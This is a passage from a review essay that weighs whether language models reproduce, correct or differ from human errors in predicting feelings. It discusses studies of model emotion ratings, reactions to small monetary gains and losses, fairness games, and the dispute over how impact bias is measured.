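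The larger problem is that correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together and ignores how far apart they are. Suppose people report feeling −1, 0 and +2 after three events, on a scale from −5 to +5, and a model predicts −2, 0 and +4. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model has doubled every reaction. With *E* for the experienced reaction, as before, and any fixed numbers *a* and *b*:

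*if model prediction = a + b × E and b is greater than 0, the correlation is 1*

When *a* is 0 and *b* is above 1, as in the example, the model exaggerates people's reactions in the way that defines impact bias, and a study that reports only correlations cannot detect this.

Suominen also found that, on a ten-point range, the model's ratings typically differed from people's by less than one point for most emotions. But GPT-4.1 rated the images 1.61 points more arousing and 1.34 points less pleasant than people did. For the videos, by contrast, its ratings were typically too low on 42 of the 48 scales in one set and 32 in the other. *Comparing ChatGPT and human ratings of affective images* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4 rated images as both less pleasant and less arousing than people did. The size and even the direction of the error seem to depend on the materials, so a researcher can't correct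 a model's answers by subtracting a fixed amount.

Several models also seem to share some of the errors. When Suominen repeated the ratings with Grok 4.1, Grok's ratings correlated more strongly with GPT-4.1's (.73, .84 and .84 in the three sets) than with people's (.65, .68 and .80). *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a test in several languages, found that models predicted conspicuous emotions such as surprise and amusement too often, and contentment and embarrassment too rarely. People who focus on a single event when predicting feelings also tend to leave out the mild ones that fill most of an ordinary day.

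Even accurate ratings of pictures and videos cannot test for the error that the tenure study found, because that error was about feelings years after the event. Suominen also used data from an earlier brain-scanning experiment in which people watched many of the same videos, but the median clip there lasted 11 seconds, which is too short for anyone to recover from it or be distracted by the rest of life. No one in these studies was asked to predict the ratings without seeing the pictures, so there is no human forecast for a model to correct.

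### Writers and their readers

Written accounts of real events come closer, because the person who lived through the event can say how it felt and other people can guess. Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, used 1,200 short accounts. The writers had named the emotion they felt and answered 21 questions about the event, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took to deal with. Five readers and GPT-4 then tried to guess the writer's answers. The results therefore include human predictions, model predictions and the writers' own reports, though those reports were from memory.

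Tak and Gratch measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Averaged over the 21 questions, agreement with the writer was .50 for the readers' combined answer and .46 for GPT-4. Agreement between GPT-4 and the readers was .63. GPT-4 agreed more with the readers than with the writer on 20 of the questions. On six, it agreed with the writer more than the readers did, but never by more than .04.

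If GPT-4 had corrected the readers' mistakes, its judgments should have been clearly closer than theirs to what the writers reported feeling. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the readers' combined judgments, which is useful if the alternative is one reader, but isn't a correction. GPT-4 and the readers may have agreed so closely because they shared the same misconceptions, or only because they had the same text, while the writers knew things they hadn't written down. Agreement scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show whether the readers and GPT-4 expected stronger feelings than the writers reported.

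GPT-4 did better on stories that researchers had invented. In the same paper, Tak and Gratch used 200 stories, each written to suggest one of 20 emotions. One was about a student who fails a quiz because her teacher forgot to assign the reading. GPT-4's ratings of how pleasant the situation was for the character correlated .96 with people's ratings, and its happiness ratings correlated .97. But those people were also readers judging a fictional character. The correlations therefore show that GPT-4 can predict what people expect a character to feel, which a model would also learn to do if it only copied people's forecasts.

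Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which the writers said what they felt. They removed the emotion words and asked 14 models to fill them in. GPT-4o chose the writer's exact word 31 per cent of the time. This was a strict test, since there were 251 possible words and many of them mean nearly the same thing. But when Shu and colleagues grouped the words by basic emotion, so that "angry" and "furious" counted as the same, the figure was still only 39 per cent. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model designed to fill in missing words, did about as well. Telling the models to reason step by step mostly made them worse.

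The models overused words such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "grateful", where people more often wrote "scared", "tired" or "happy". They sometimes chose milder words than the writers had, such as "afraid" for "terrified", and sometimes stronger ones, such as "grateful" for "thankful".

Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts where GPT-4o's word and the writer's expressed different basic emotions. Three emotion experts picked the word that fitted better, without knowing which one was the writer's. A majority preferred the model's word in 97 posts and the writer's in 89, and judged both equally good in five. There was no majority for the other 22. The experts tended to choose the model's word because it was more specific or matched the textbook definition of an emotion. When they chose the writer's word, it was more often because it suited the rest of the post.

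The experts agreed with one another only a little better than chance, so the lead of 97 to 89 means little. The more important finding is that in all 213 posts someone had already said what they felt, and trained observers were as likely to choose something else as to choose that feeling. A model's prediction can therefore seem right to experts and still be wrong about the person. This weakens any study that scores a model's predictions by how plausible observers find them.

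### Diaries and phone surveys

Short diary entries test experience more directly, because people rate their mood on the same day and memory has less time to distort it. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied 652 reports that 11 employees of a Japanese electronics company wrote over six months. In each report, the employee wrote a few lines and rated that day's happiness from 0 to 10. The entries were often indirect. For example, one person in the wider project wrote that the best thing about working from home was being able to nap, and gave the day a 7. A small Japanese version of Llama 3.1 estimated the writer's score from each entry.

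The estimates followed some people's moods closely and others' not at all, with correlations from −.05 to .81. The average error on the ten-point scale was 0.76 points for the best-predicted person and 4.39 for the worst. One employee reported an 8 every day, but the estimates varied. For another, who often used the phrase "A nice day that...", the estimates were unrelated to the ratings. An older language model trained on rated reports from a different company did about as well as Llama.

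*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and more people. For about two weeks, 108 adults recorded a one-minute diary each day about the most significant thing that had happened, and completed a long questionnaire about their symptoms. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts, and the researchers averaged the scores. The averaged scores correlated with people's own reports at .42 for differences in overall symptoms between people, and at .28 for daily changes from a person's usual level. The correlations were highest for negative affectivity, the tendency to feel bad, at .61 and .43 respectively.

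Ringwald and colleagues point out that the .42 is almost the same as the agreement earlier research found between people's own reports and those of their friends, relatives or clinicians. It is impressive that models can do this from a minute of speech a day. But as with the Reddit posts and the readers, the models only matched a human observer, and they would have to do better to support the view that they correct people's errors.

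Predicting one person's changes in mood is difficult with other data too. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives of Adolescents*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT rate the emotions in 7,680 short phone-survey answers from 97 teenagers. They then fitted a separate statistical model for each teenager to predict negative mood from GPT's ratings. On average, these models explained about 10 per cent of the variation in mood, equivalent to a correlation of roughly .3. GPT's ratings did better than older methods based on counting words or topics, but predictions that combined all the methods came closer to the teenagers' actual scores.

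One difficulty is that what people write and what they feel can change separately. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) describes a trial that compared an AI tool for practising mindfulness with an ordinary chatbot. The tone of participants' writing became more positive with the tool than with the chatbot, but the two groups' ratings of their own mood did not differ reliably. Using a model to estimate mood from the writing would have suggested a benefit that the participants' own ratings did not reliably show.

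In all of these studies, the models read the text after the event, when the writer had often already said how it felt. This is easier than forecasting. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024) tested whether writing predicts later symptoms. Participants wrote about their past two weeks and completed a depression questionnaire, which they repeated three weeks later. The emotional tone of the writing predicted whether their symptoms would get better or worse, even after the researchers controlled for current symptoms and mood. AI tools that rated the tone predicted the change as well as human raters did. However, the raters and the tools judged only the tone of the writing, and neither was asked to predict how anyone would feel.

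### Knowing about a bias and allowing for it

Models have also trained on the research about forecasting errors, but a chatbot that can explain impact bias may still not allow for it in its own predictions. Most of the women on the speed dates still preferred the profile after it had helped them less than a stranger's rating. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict people's choices between gambles. It predicted that people would mostly follow expected value, even though it must have trained on much of the literature on such choices, which is at least as large as the one on affective forecasting.

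A model may not use what it has learned unless the prompt mentions it. Reports of low life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa are easy to find in published surveys, but Claude's predictions for the region improved only when Pataranutaporn and colleagues put the fact in the prompt. Walsh and Ayton describe a similar finding in people by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, who studied how people expect to feel about illness. Participants' forecasts became less extreme after exercises that drew attention to how people adapt, but exercises meant to broaden their focus had little effect. People know from their own lives that they get used to things, but apparently don't use that knowledge unless reminded of it.

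The famous studies are poor tests of whether a model has this problem, because the model may have memorized their results. A model could give roughly the right answer about how assistant professors feel a few years after being denied tenure because it has trained on the 1998 paper or one of its many summaries. The same model might still badly overestimate how long a baker will mind having to move her shop across town, because no psychologist has published the answer.

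## The view that models make errors people do not make

On the third view, models' errors differ from people's in kind or in direction. A model might expect a move of two streets to upset the baker as much as a move across the city, or expect a small saving on rent to please her more than an equal loss of trade would upset her. Her neighbours might exaggerate how long she will mind, but they would still expect the longer move to be worse. The model's errors could come from the lopsided record of feelings in its training text, or from a bias that post-training adds.

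If this view is right, the share of the human error reproduced should often fall below 0, because the model errs in the opposite direction from people. When people's forecasts are accurate, *F − E* is zero, so the share is undefined and any error in the model's prediction is one people did not make. A share far above 1 is harder to interpret, because the model could be exaggerating the human mistake or making a different one in the same direction.

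### Winning twenty pence

The most detailed evidence concerns small sums of money. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) told models that they would pick one of two shapes at random and would win, or lose, a stated amount if they picked the correct one. The models rated how they would feel about that result, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg used 20 amounts between £0.20 and £12 and put each question in a separate prompt, so the models could not compare amounts. Of the ten models, nine were assistants and one was a base model.

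Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve to each model's ratings:

*rating = β × amount^ρ*

For losses, the rating has a minus sign in front. β is the strength of the rating for £1, because 1 raised to any power is 1. ρ describes how fast the rating grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, doubling the money doubles the rating. If ρ is 0.5, it takes four times the money to double the rating, and if ρ is 0, 20 pence and £12 get the same rating. Gains and losses each have their own β and ρ.

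| | β for gains | β for losses | ρ for gains | ρ for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 13.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.9 | 29.8 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.7 | 8.0 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | 17.2 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 27.8 | 21.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 nano | 26.7 | 23.0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
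| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 23.3 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Every ρ in the table is 0.37 or lower, so the amount made little difference to the ratings. On GPT-4o mini's curve, winning 20 pence rates about 46 out of 50, which leaves almost no room for £12 to rate higher. GPT-5.2's ratings of gains rose the most, but only from about 9 for 20 pence to about 30 for £12.

People's sensitivity to money also falls as the amounts grow, but much less. The standard human estimate of ρ is 0.88, at which £12 counts for about 37 times as much as 20 pence, compared with 3.4 times at GPT-5.2's 0.30. However, the human figure comes from choices between gambles, not ratings of feelings. The rating scale also stops at 50, which pushes ratings of large amounts closer together, and Marks and Vollberg have not yet repeated the test with a wider scale.

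The other main finding is that eight of the nine assistants had a higher β for gains than for losses. The limited scale cannot explain this, because it has as much room for losses as for gains. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly than gains below about £2 and gains more strongly above it.

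Marks and Vollberg call this silicon gain amplification, and contrast it with two findings about people. Participants in a 2016 study with a similar task rated gains and losses about equally strongly. When people choose between gambles, they typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, which economists call loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg also cite a 2006 paper, *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, which argues that people expect losses to hurt more than they do. If so, people's forecasts lean in the opposite direction from these models' ratings, as the third view predicts.

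But the evidence for loss aversion in people's feelings is mixed, and Marks and Vollberg note that it can even reverse with small amounts, which are the only amounts they used. A model that rates a £5 win above a £5 loss may therefore be less unusual than it looks when compared with gambling choices.

### The same win in a list

Marks and Vollberg also gave two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, all 40 gains and losses in a single prompt. ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so the curves became almost straight lines. GPT-5 nano rated gains and losses equally, and Kimi rated losses slightly more strongly. GPT-5 nano had rated a £12 win at about 40 when it was presented on its own, but usually rated it at 12 in the list.

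In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano simply returned each amount, rounded to a whole number, as its rating, so losing £12 scored −12. The straight line in its ratings is therefore poor evidence that comparing amounts improved its predictions of how people feel about money. Kimi used the whole scale, rating a win of 20 pence at about 1 and a win of £12 at about 50, which looks more like the result of comparing the amounts.

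In another version, the two models rated one amount at a time but could see their earlier answers. ρ was then between 0.34 and 0.56. Kimi no longer reliably rated gains more strongly than losses. GPT-5 nano still did so for small amounts, but rated losses more strongly above about £10. Marks and Vollberg repeated the test with rises and falls in share prices. Both models again rated gains more strongly when they rated each change on its own, but neither did so reliably when it could see its earlier ratings.

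This version is the closest to what human participants do, since someone rating a fortieth amount remembers some of the other 39. Part of the apparent difference between models and people may therefore come from giving the models no other amounts for comparison. But models in everyday use often have none either. When a model has to predict how a customer will feel about a £5 refund, the prompt is unlikely to list a range of other refunds.

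The models' choices fit the same explanation, since a choice always presents one amount alongside another. When the models chose between a gamble and a certain amount, most followed expected value closely, and the preference for gains largely disappeared.

The models gave all these ratings in the first person, as study participants, so the ratings don't show what the same models would predict for a user. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, give some reason to expect those predictions to be similar. During 100 conversations with each of eight models, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. The ratings changed little when they asked about the user instead. But the largest of these models had only 27 billion parameters, and another model played the user, so there were no human feelings to check the ratings against.

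### Training text or post-training

Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models' preference for gains could come from post-training or from the training text. Post-training rewards agreeable, positive language, which might lead models to overstate how good people feel about good news. If so, simulated users would also be too easy to please. In the training text, the skew could arise because positive emotion words are more common than negative ones across languages, even though bad events usually affect people more than good ones. For example, people may write about how thrilled they are to find a £10 note but not mention losing one.

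Testing a base model can help to separate the two. Marks and Vollberg gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about a win or a loss and took the number it continued with as its rating. The ratings averaged about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5, so the preference for gains was there before any post-training. However, the evidence is thin, because it comes from one model and an earlier version of the prompt that left out the odds of winning, and gains had the higher β in only 62 per cent of the runs. The provider has since withdrawn the model, so Marks and Vollberg could not repeat the test with the corrected prompt.

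*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) also traces an error to the stages before post-training. The researchers asked 72 people and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to imagine everyday situations in which they felt a named emotion, then answer 17 questions, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took. The models described more typical cases of each emotion than people did, with answers that varied less within each of the 15 emotions and overlapped less between them. Models from different companies also agreed with one another more closely than groups of people did.

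The researchers then tested six versions of a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, saved at different points in its training. The sharp separation was already there after mid-training, the stage just before post-training, and different kinds of post-training left it unchanged. People and models imagined the same situations, so the study compares models with what people imagine they would feel, not with what they actually feel. Models that simply copied people's expectations should have passed this test. But the researchers looked at how the emotions relate to one another, so their result doesn't show that models expect stronger feelings than people do.

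Post-training can still change the numbers a model gives. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models how likely something was to succeed and, in a separate prompt, how likely it was to fail. They scored each pair of answers as follows:

*score = probability of success + probability of failure − 100*

Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with the assistants built from them. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. They call a positive score optimism, but a model that gives success 90 and failure 10 scores 0, while one that gives 60 to each scores 20. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model predicts good outcomes, and it doesn't measure how strongly the model predicts people will feel. The results do suggest that different companies' post-training can shift a model's answers in opposite directions, so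 testing the Llama base model cannot show where the preference for gains comes from in other families.

### Strong feelings about a few points

Two of the comparisons so far lacked people's actual reactions to the same events. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) collected them with a game about fairness. Its 1,017 Chinese-speaking participants watched one player divide 30 points with another, equally or unequally, with splits as uneven as 20 to 10. Immediately after seeing each split, participants rated how good or bad they felt, from −100 to +100, and how stirred up they felt. They could then give up some of their own points to wipe out the first player's earnings. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 played the same 60 rounds, and each run used one human participant's age, gender and psychological test scores.

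After unfair splits, the models' ratings were 19 points (DeepSeek-V3) to 48 points (DeepSeek-R1) more negative than people's. After fair splits, three of the four models gave more positive ratings than people did, o3-mini by 21 points, while GPT-3.5's ratings were 46 points more negative. All four models' ratings of emotional arousal were higher than people's after both fair and unfair splits.

Despite the title, participants rated their feelings on general scales, from bad to good and from calm to excited, rather than rating outrage or anger. They rated what they felt at that moment, not what they expected to feel. The events were very small, since a participant's own points were worth 0.01 yuan each, a fraction of a US cent, and the other players were simulated. Over sixty such rounds, most people would become less indignant as they got bored. A model does not get bored, and it may respond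 to the word "unfair" as it is used in written accounts, which mostly describe injustices serious enough to write about.

The models' decisions, like the ratings of 20 pence and £12, were insensitive to amount. People punished more often as the splits became more unequal, whereas the models rarely punished a split of 15 to 15, punished far more often at 16 to 14, and stayed at a high rate after that. In every model except GPT-3.5, punishment was also more strongly correlated with feelings than it was in people. After controlling for the cost, the correlation between how good a split felt and how often the observer punished it was −.73 for o3-mini and −.19 for people. People often felt bad about a split but did not punish it.

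### Emotions that models find too often

If models generally exaggerate feelings, they should also find emotion in writing where people see none. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, using 2,000 Reddit comments that several people had labelled using 27 emotion categories and a neutral one. Three of the four models found disapproval more often than the annotators did, by 18 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini, 16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT and Claude also found annoyance about 10 points more often than the annotators did, and all three models labelled comments neutral less often. Qwen3-8B labelled comments neutral 16 points more often than the annotators did.

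Some of this comes from how the researchers prompted the models and scaled the labels. The prompt told the models to select every emotion that applied. The researchers scaled the human labels for each comment to add up to 1, while GPT's labels added up to about 0.57 more, so GPT was partly choosing more labels overall, not only more negative ones. The human labels also came from readers and may not match what the writers felt.

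In other tests, models over-predicted different emotions. In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), GPT-5.5 labelled 1,000 short scenes that contained no explicit emotional cues. It found relief in 96 per cent of the scenes where people found it, but only 42 per cent of its relief labels were correct. Shu and colleagues likewise found that models overused the word "relieved". Yet GPT-5.4 mini hardly over-predicted relief in the Reddit comments. GPT-5.5 over-predicted embarrassment, whereas the models in *Tears or Cheers?* under-predicted it. In that study, one model over-predicted surprise in response to images in Arabic but not in the other languages.

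These results support the third view in one respect. No human bias would explain why a model labels text as surprised in Arabic but not in other languages, or why Qwen3-8B labels comments as neutral when Llama labels them as disapproving. But the results count against the idea that all models share a positive skew. Some of the companies whose models rated small wins so highly also made models that predicted too much disapproval on Reddit. A correction that works for one model and task could make predictions worse for another.

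### Impact bias under another name

A model that expects a stronger reaction than people report has not necessarily copied people's impact bias. In the fairness game, the models' ratings were more extreme than people's actual feelings, but nobody asked people to forecast their feelings about those splits. Suppose the average participant rated an unfair split −10 and a model rated it −40. If people reading about the game expected to feel −40, the ratio would be 1, and the model would only have copied their mistake. If they expected −20, the ratio would be 3. If they correctly expected −10, they would have no impact bias to copy, and the model would have made an error that people did not.

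So the most direct test would be to describe the game to a new group of people and ask how they would feel. The money ratings come a little closer to this, because Marks and Vollberg report that people's expected and experienced feelings follow curves of a similar shape. Neither curve shows the models' marked preference for gains, which suggests that the models make an error of their own, at least when they rate amounts one at a time. However, the human results came from earlier research with other participants, not from the same prompts.

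In Gilbert and colleagues' studies, though not in all research, the impact bias was much larger for bad events than for good ones. A model that had learned the bias from people should therefore exaggerate reactions to bad events most, but most of the models Marks and Vollberg tested gave their strongest ratings to gains. The comparison is loose, because losing £5 is very different from losing an election.

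Comparing predictions for different times after an event may distinguish the explanations better. The assistant professors reliably exaggerated the effect of a refusal only for the first five years. If a model has copied impact bias, its exaggeration should fade at about the same point as people's. A model that only tends to choose extreme numbers should exaggerate the effect by similar proportions on the first evening, in the fifth year and in the tenth. The money and fairness studies asked only about immediate reactions, so their results cannot be used to distinguish these patterns.

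A wider scale would also help. A model that answers 46 out of 50 for a 20 pence win may have learned that people usually rate good news near the top of a scale, rather than predicting that the winner would be overjoyed. Asking the model which of two events would please someone more, or fixing the top of the scale to a particular event such as the birth of a child, would show whether it overestimates people's feelings or only their ratings.

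*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) already contains most of the data needed for a direct test. It includes 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people who rated how strong their positive and negative feelings had been. Five observers read each of 500 accounts and put themselves in the writer's place, and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same. The stronger models matched or beat the observers on some tasks but had trouble identifying positive emotions.

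Observers rated negative feelings slightly lower than the people who had felt them, the reverse of impact bias. A model that rated them too high would therefore be making an error that these observers did not make. But Sun, Gross and colleagues measured errors in intensity by their root mean square, which treats a rating two points too high the same as one two points too low. Averaging the signed errors would show whether the models tend to rate feelings too high or too low, though the writers' ratings came from memory and the observers were judging past events, not forecasting new ones.

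## What counts as the right answer

All three views compare a model with a human error. If people forecast a feeling correctly, a model has no error to copy or correct. Psychologists have disagreed since at least 2012 about how often people forecast correctly, and much of the disagreement is about how people interpret the question they are asked.

### Two questions that sound alike

Suppose a researcher asks a voter to imagine that her candidate has lost, then asks how happy she will be in general a few days later. She has just pictured the defeat, so she assumes the question is about that and answers 3 out of 9. After the election, the researcher asks how happy she is in general, without mentioning politics. She thinks of her job and her children and answers 6. By the usual measure, she overestimated her unhappiness by 3 points. But she might well have answered 3 if the researcher had asked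 how she felt about the defeat.

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argued that this misunderstanding inflates the impact bias. The misunderstanding differs from focalism, in which people understand the question but wrongly expect the event to dominate their mood. To test the idea, the study asked 394 American students, three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, to predict how happy they would be a few days after a win for Barack Obama, on a scale from 1 to 9. Half predicted their happiness in general and half their happiness about the result, but the wording made almost no difference. Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 for happiness in general and 7.50 for happiness about his win. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, averaged 3.01 and 3.06.

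After Obama won, how accurate students' predictions appeared depended on the wording of the question. Students who rated their happiness in general showed the usual impact bias, having overestimated how much the result would affect them, and the bias was much larger among McCain's supporters. Students who rated their happiness about the result had predicted it well. McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected.

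In a follow-up, 99 other students predicted their general happiness after an election win and then said what they thought the question had meant. Levine and colleagues offered two pairs of possible meanings, and 75 per cent of students chose the meaning about the election from one pair and 81 per cent from the other. Students who misread the question this way had also predicted more happiness than those who understood it.

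Levine and colleagues ran a stronger test using an exam, because they could change how students understood the question. Psychology students predicted how happy they would be "in general" during the week after getting their grade. Some first predicted how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, so they were unlikely to think the "in general" question was asking about the grade again. The table covers the 140 students whose grades were lower than they had expected.

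| What students rated, from 1 to 9 | Forecast | Report after the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general, asked the usual way | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| Happiness in general, after the two extra questions | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| Happiness about the grade | 4.34 | 4.04 |

The extra questions cut the exaggeration from 1.94 points to 0.63, but the students who understood the question better still expected a bad grade to spoil their week more than it did.

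A model could also misunderstand the question. If a prompt describes a disappointing grade and asks how the student will feel in general, the model may predict how she will feel about the grade. Its answer would then match people's forecasts even though the model showed no focalism. Researchers could check this by adding the two extra questions to the prompt. If the prediction rose from about 4.4 to about 5.4, as the students' did, the original wording probably contributed to the low prediction.

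### The reply, and a two-minute delay

Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. When people reported their feelings after a delay, the exaggeration averaged 0.80 standard deviations for general feelings but only 0.37 for feelings about the event. When they reported immediately, it averaged 0.16 for general feelings and −0.01 for feelings about the event.

In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied that the analysis left out many studies that contradicted it, miscoded others and merged conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. They argued that correcting these errors leaves no support for the claim that people predict the initial strength of their feelings fairly well. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) wrote that Wilson and Gilbert's changes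 would raise the 0.37 to 0.53 and the −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

Those two averages each came from only seven studies, so a few coding decisions can change them a lot. If Wilson and Gilbert are right, people moderately overestimate even their feelings about the event. But in both sides' figures, the overestimate is largest when people report their general feelings after a delay, which is how psychologists have usually measured it.

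The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. In Wilson and Gilbert's view, people are clearly still thinking about an event two minutes later. To test this, Levine and colleagues gave 94 people a short summary of a news article about a child's death and asked them to predict how bad the full article would make them feel. The forecasts averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Among other people who read the full article, those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different from the forecast. Those who first answered questions such as how well written the story was averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The same average forecast was thus 0.59, 1.51 or 1.99 points too high, depending on what readers did between finishing the article and rating their feelings.

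Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism could cause the misunderstanding, since someone who expects an event to dominate her life may assume that every question is about it. But Levine and colleagues found that students who cared more about the election were not reliably more likely to misunderstand the question, and neither were students who made more extreme forecasts about their grade. However, a single rating of importance is only a rough measure of how much someone expects an event to affect her. The exam results suggest that both explanations are partly right, because clarifying the question removed about two-thirds of the exaggeration.

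### When people overestimate and when they underestimate

In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) separated three things that studies of impact bias usually combine: how strongly people feel about an event, how often they feel that way, and how much the event affects their overall mood. They followed 643 students waiting for an exam grade and 706 people with a clear preference in the 2016 US presidential election.

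Two days after getting their grade, the students felt less strongly about it than they had forecast, by an average of 0.36 points on a nine-point scale. They overestimated the effect on their mood by 0.55 points and how often they would have these feelings by 1.16 points. The overestimate was 2.02 points with the usual question, which asks about feelings in general.

People's forecasts of how strongly they would feel about the election result were almost exactly right on average. They overestimated how often they would feel that way by 1.37 points and the effect on their mood by 1.25, both on 11-point scales, whereas strength of feeling was measured on a nine-point scale. The overestimate for mood grew from 0.84 points in the week of the election to 1.76 three weeks later. So a voter who expects to be furious whenever she thinks about the result is probably right, but she will be furious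 less often than she expects.

The accuracy of people's forecasts also depends on the stakes. In one experiment, Lench and colleagues told students that they had not been selected for a paid study. Students had overestimated how unhappy they would be by 1.26 points when the study paid $5, but the average error was close to zero when it paid $100. Many tests of models use stakes nearer to $5, such as the fairness game played for fractions of a cent. If the same pattern holds there, people's forecasts would be badly exaggerated, and a model that predicted strong feelings might only be copying them.

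People also underestimate some reactions. Lench and colleagues cite research in which people underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to a stranger and how strongly they would react to something they had not imagined in detail, such as the smell of baking cookies.

The direction of an error isn't always obvious. For *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, Christophe and Hansenne (2021) asked 295 people to choose an event in their own lives about four weeks away, such as dinner at a mother-in-law's house. Participants predicted how they would feel about it shortly afterwards, from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good). The average forecast was 6.99. When the researchers telephoned within eight hours of the event, the average rating was 7.49.

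Christophe and Hansenne call this underestimation, and found more of it for bad events than for good ones. But if someone predicts a 3 for the dinner and later rates it a 5, she underestimated her rating because she overestimated how bad the dinner would be. That counts as an exaggeration in the usual formula for impact bias. Anyone who combines good and bad events to test a model has to reverse the sign of the error for the bad ones, or exaggerations of good and bad events may cancel out.

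### Right order, wrong level

Suppose three patients waiting for test results forecast that bad news would cause them distress of 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and after bad news they report 2, 4 and 6. Each forecast is 3 points too high, but the forecasts rank the patients correctly. A clinic with time to counsel only one of them could use the forecasts to choose the patient who will be most distressed. A model that predicted 4 for all three would get the average right, but the clinic could not use its predictions to decide whom to counsel.

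The psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling examined this difference in 2012, using the raw data from 16 studies with 1,074 participants. In every study, each participant forecast their feelings about an event and later reported them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, people were poor at forecasting the absolute level of their feelings, but their forecasts were better at predicting who would feel worse than whom. Gosling gave the example of a clinic that gives HIV results and wants to know which clients will need the most support.

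Levine and colleagues report, however, that the average correlation between forecast and experienced feelings in Mathieu and Gosling's analysis was only .28, so forecasts accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in what people felt. Correlations also depend on who is in the sample. When Levine and colleagues asked students how they felt about Obama's win, the correlation with their forecasts was .89, but the sample included supporters of both candidates, and anyone could have predicted that Obama's supporters would be happier. A model could get a high correlation in the same way, knowing only which side each person was on.

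Order can also mean how one person's days rank against each other. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) followed 209 adults in Australia for a week. Every evening, participants predicted how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. An app prompted them nine times during that day to report how they felt, and in the evening they rated the day as a whole.

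When one person forecast 10 points more negative feeling than another, she went on to report about 8 points more from moment to moment. But when a person forecast 10 points more than was usual for her, she reported only about 2.5 points more. People knew fairly well how their usual mood compared with other people's, but were much worse at predicting which of their own days would be bad.

In Moeck and colleagues' study, whether people's forecasts were accurate on average depended on which ratings they were compared with. Forecasts of negative feelings averaged 29.5, the same as the ratings people gave from memory at the end of the day, but ratings given during the day averaged 23.7. A model that predicted 29.5 would therefore match the end-of-day average but overestimate the daytime average by about 6 points.

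### Five years after a life event

*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Stutzer and Odermatt, 2017) studied bigger events than grades and elections. It used panel data, which come from interviewing the same people repeatedly over many years. In their first interview after being widowed, losing a job, becoming disabled, marrying, separating or divorcing, people forecast their life satisfaction. The study compared each forecast with the satisfaction the same person reported five years later.

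The forecasts were systematically wrong. After widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, at least part of the error seems to come from people adapting more than they foresaw. That means a widow recovers more than she expected, and some of a newlywed's extra happiness wears off.

These data avoid two problems in the tenure study, which included few professors who had been denied tenure and compared one group's forecasts with another group's reports. A misunderstood question is also a less likely explanation here, because both ratings were of life as a whole. So the panel results are good evidence that people misjudge how they adapt, even if Levine and colleagues are right about how people answer questions about elections and exams.

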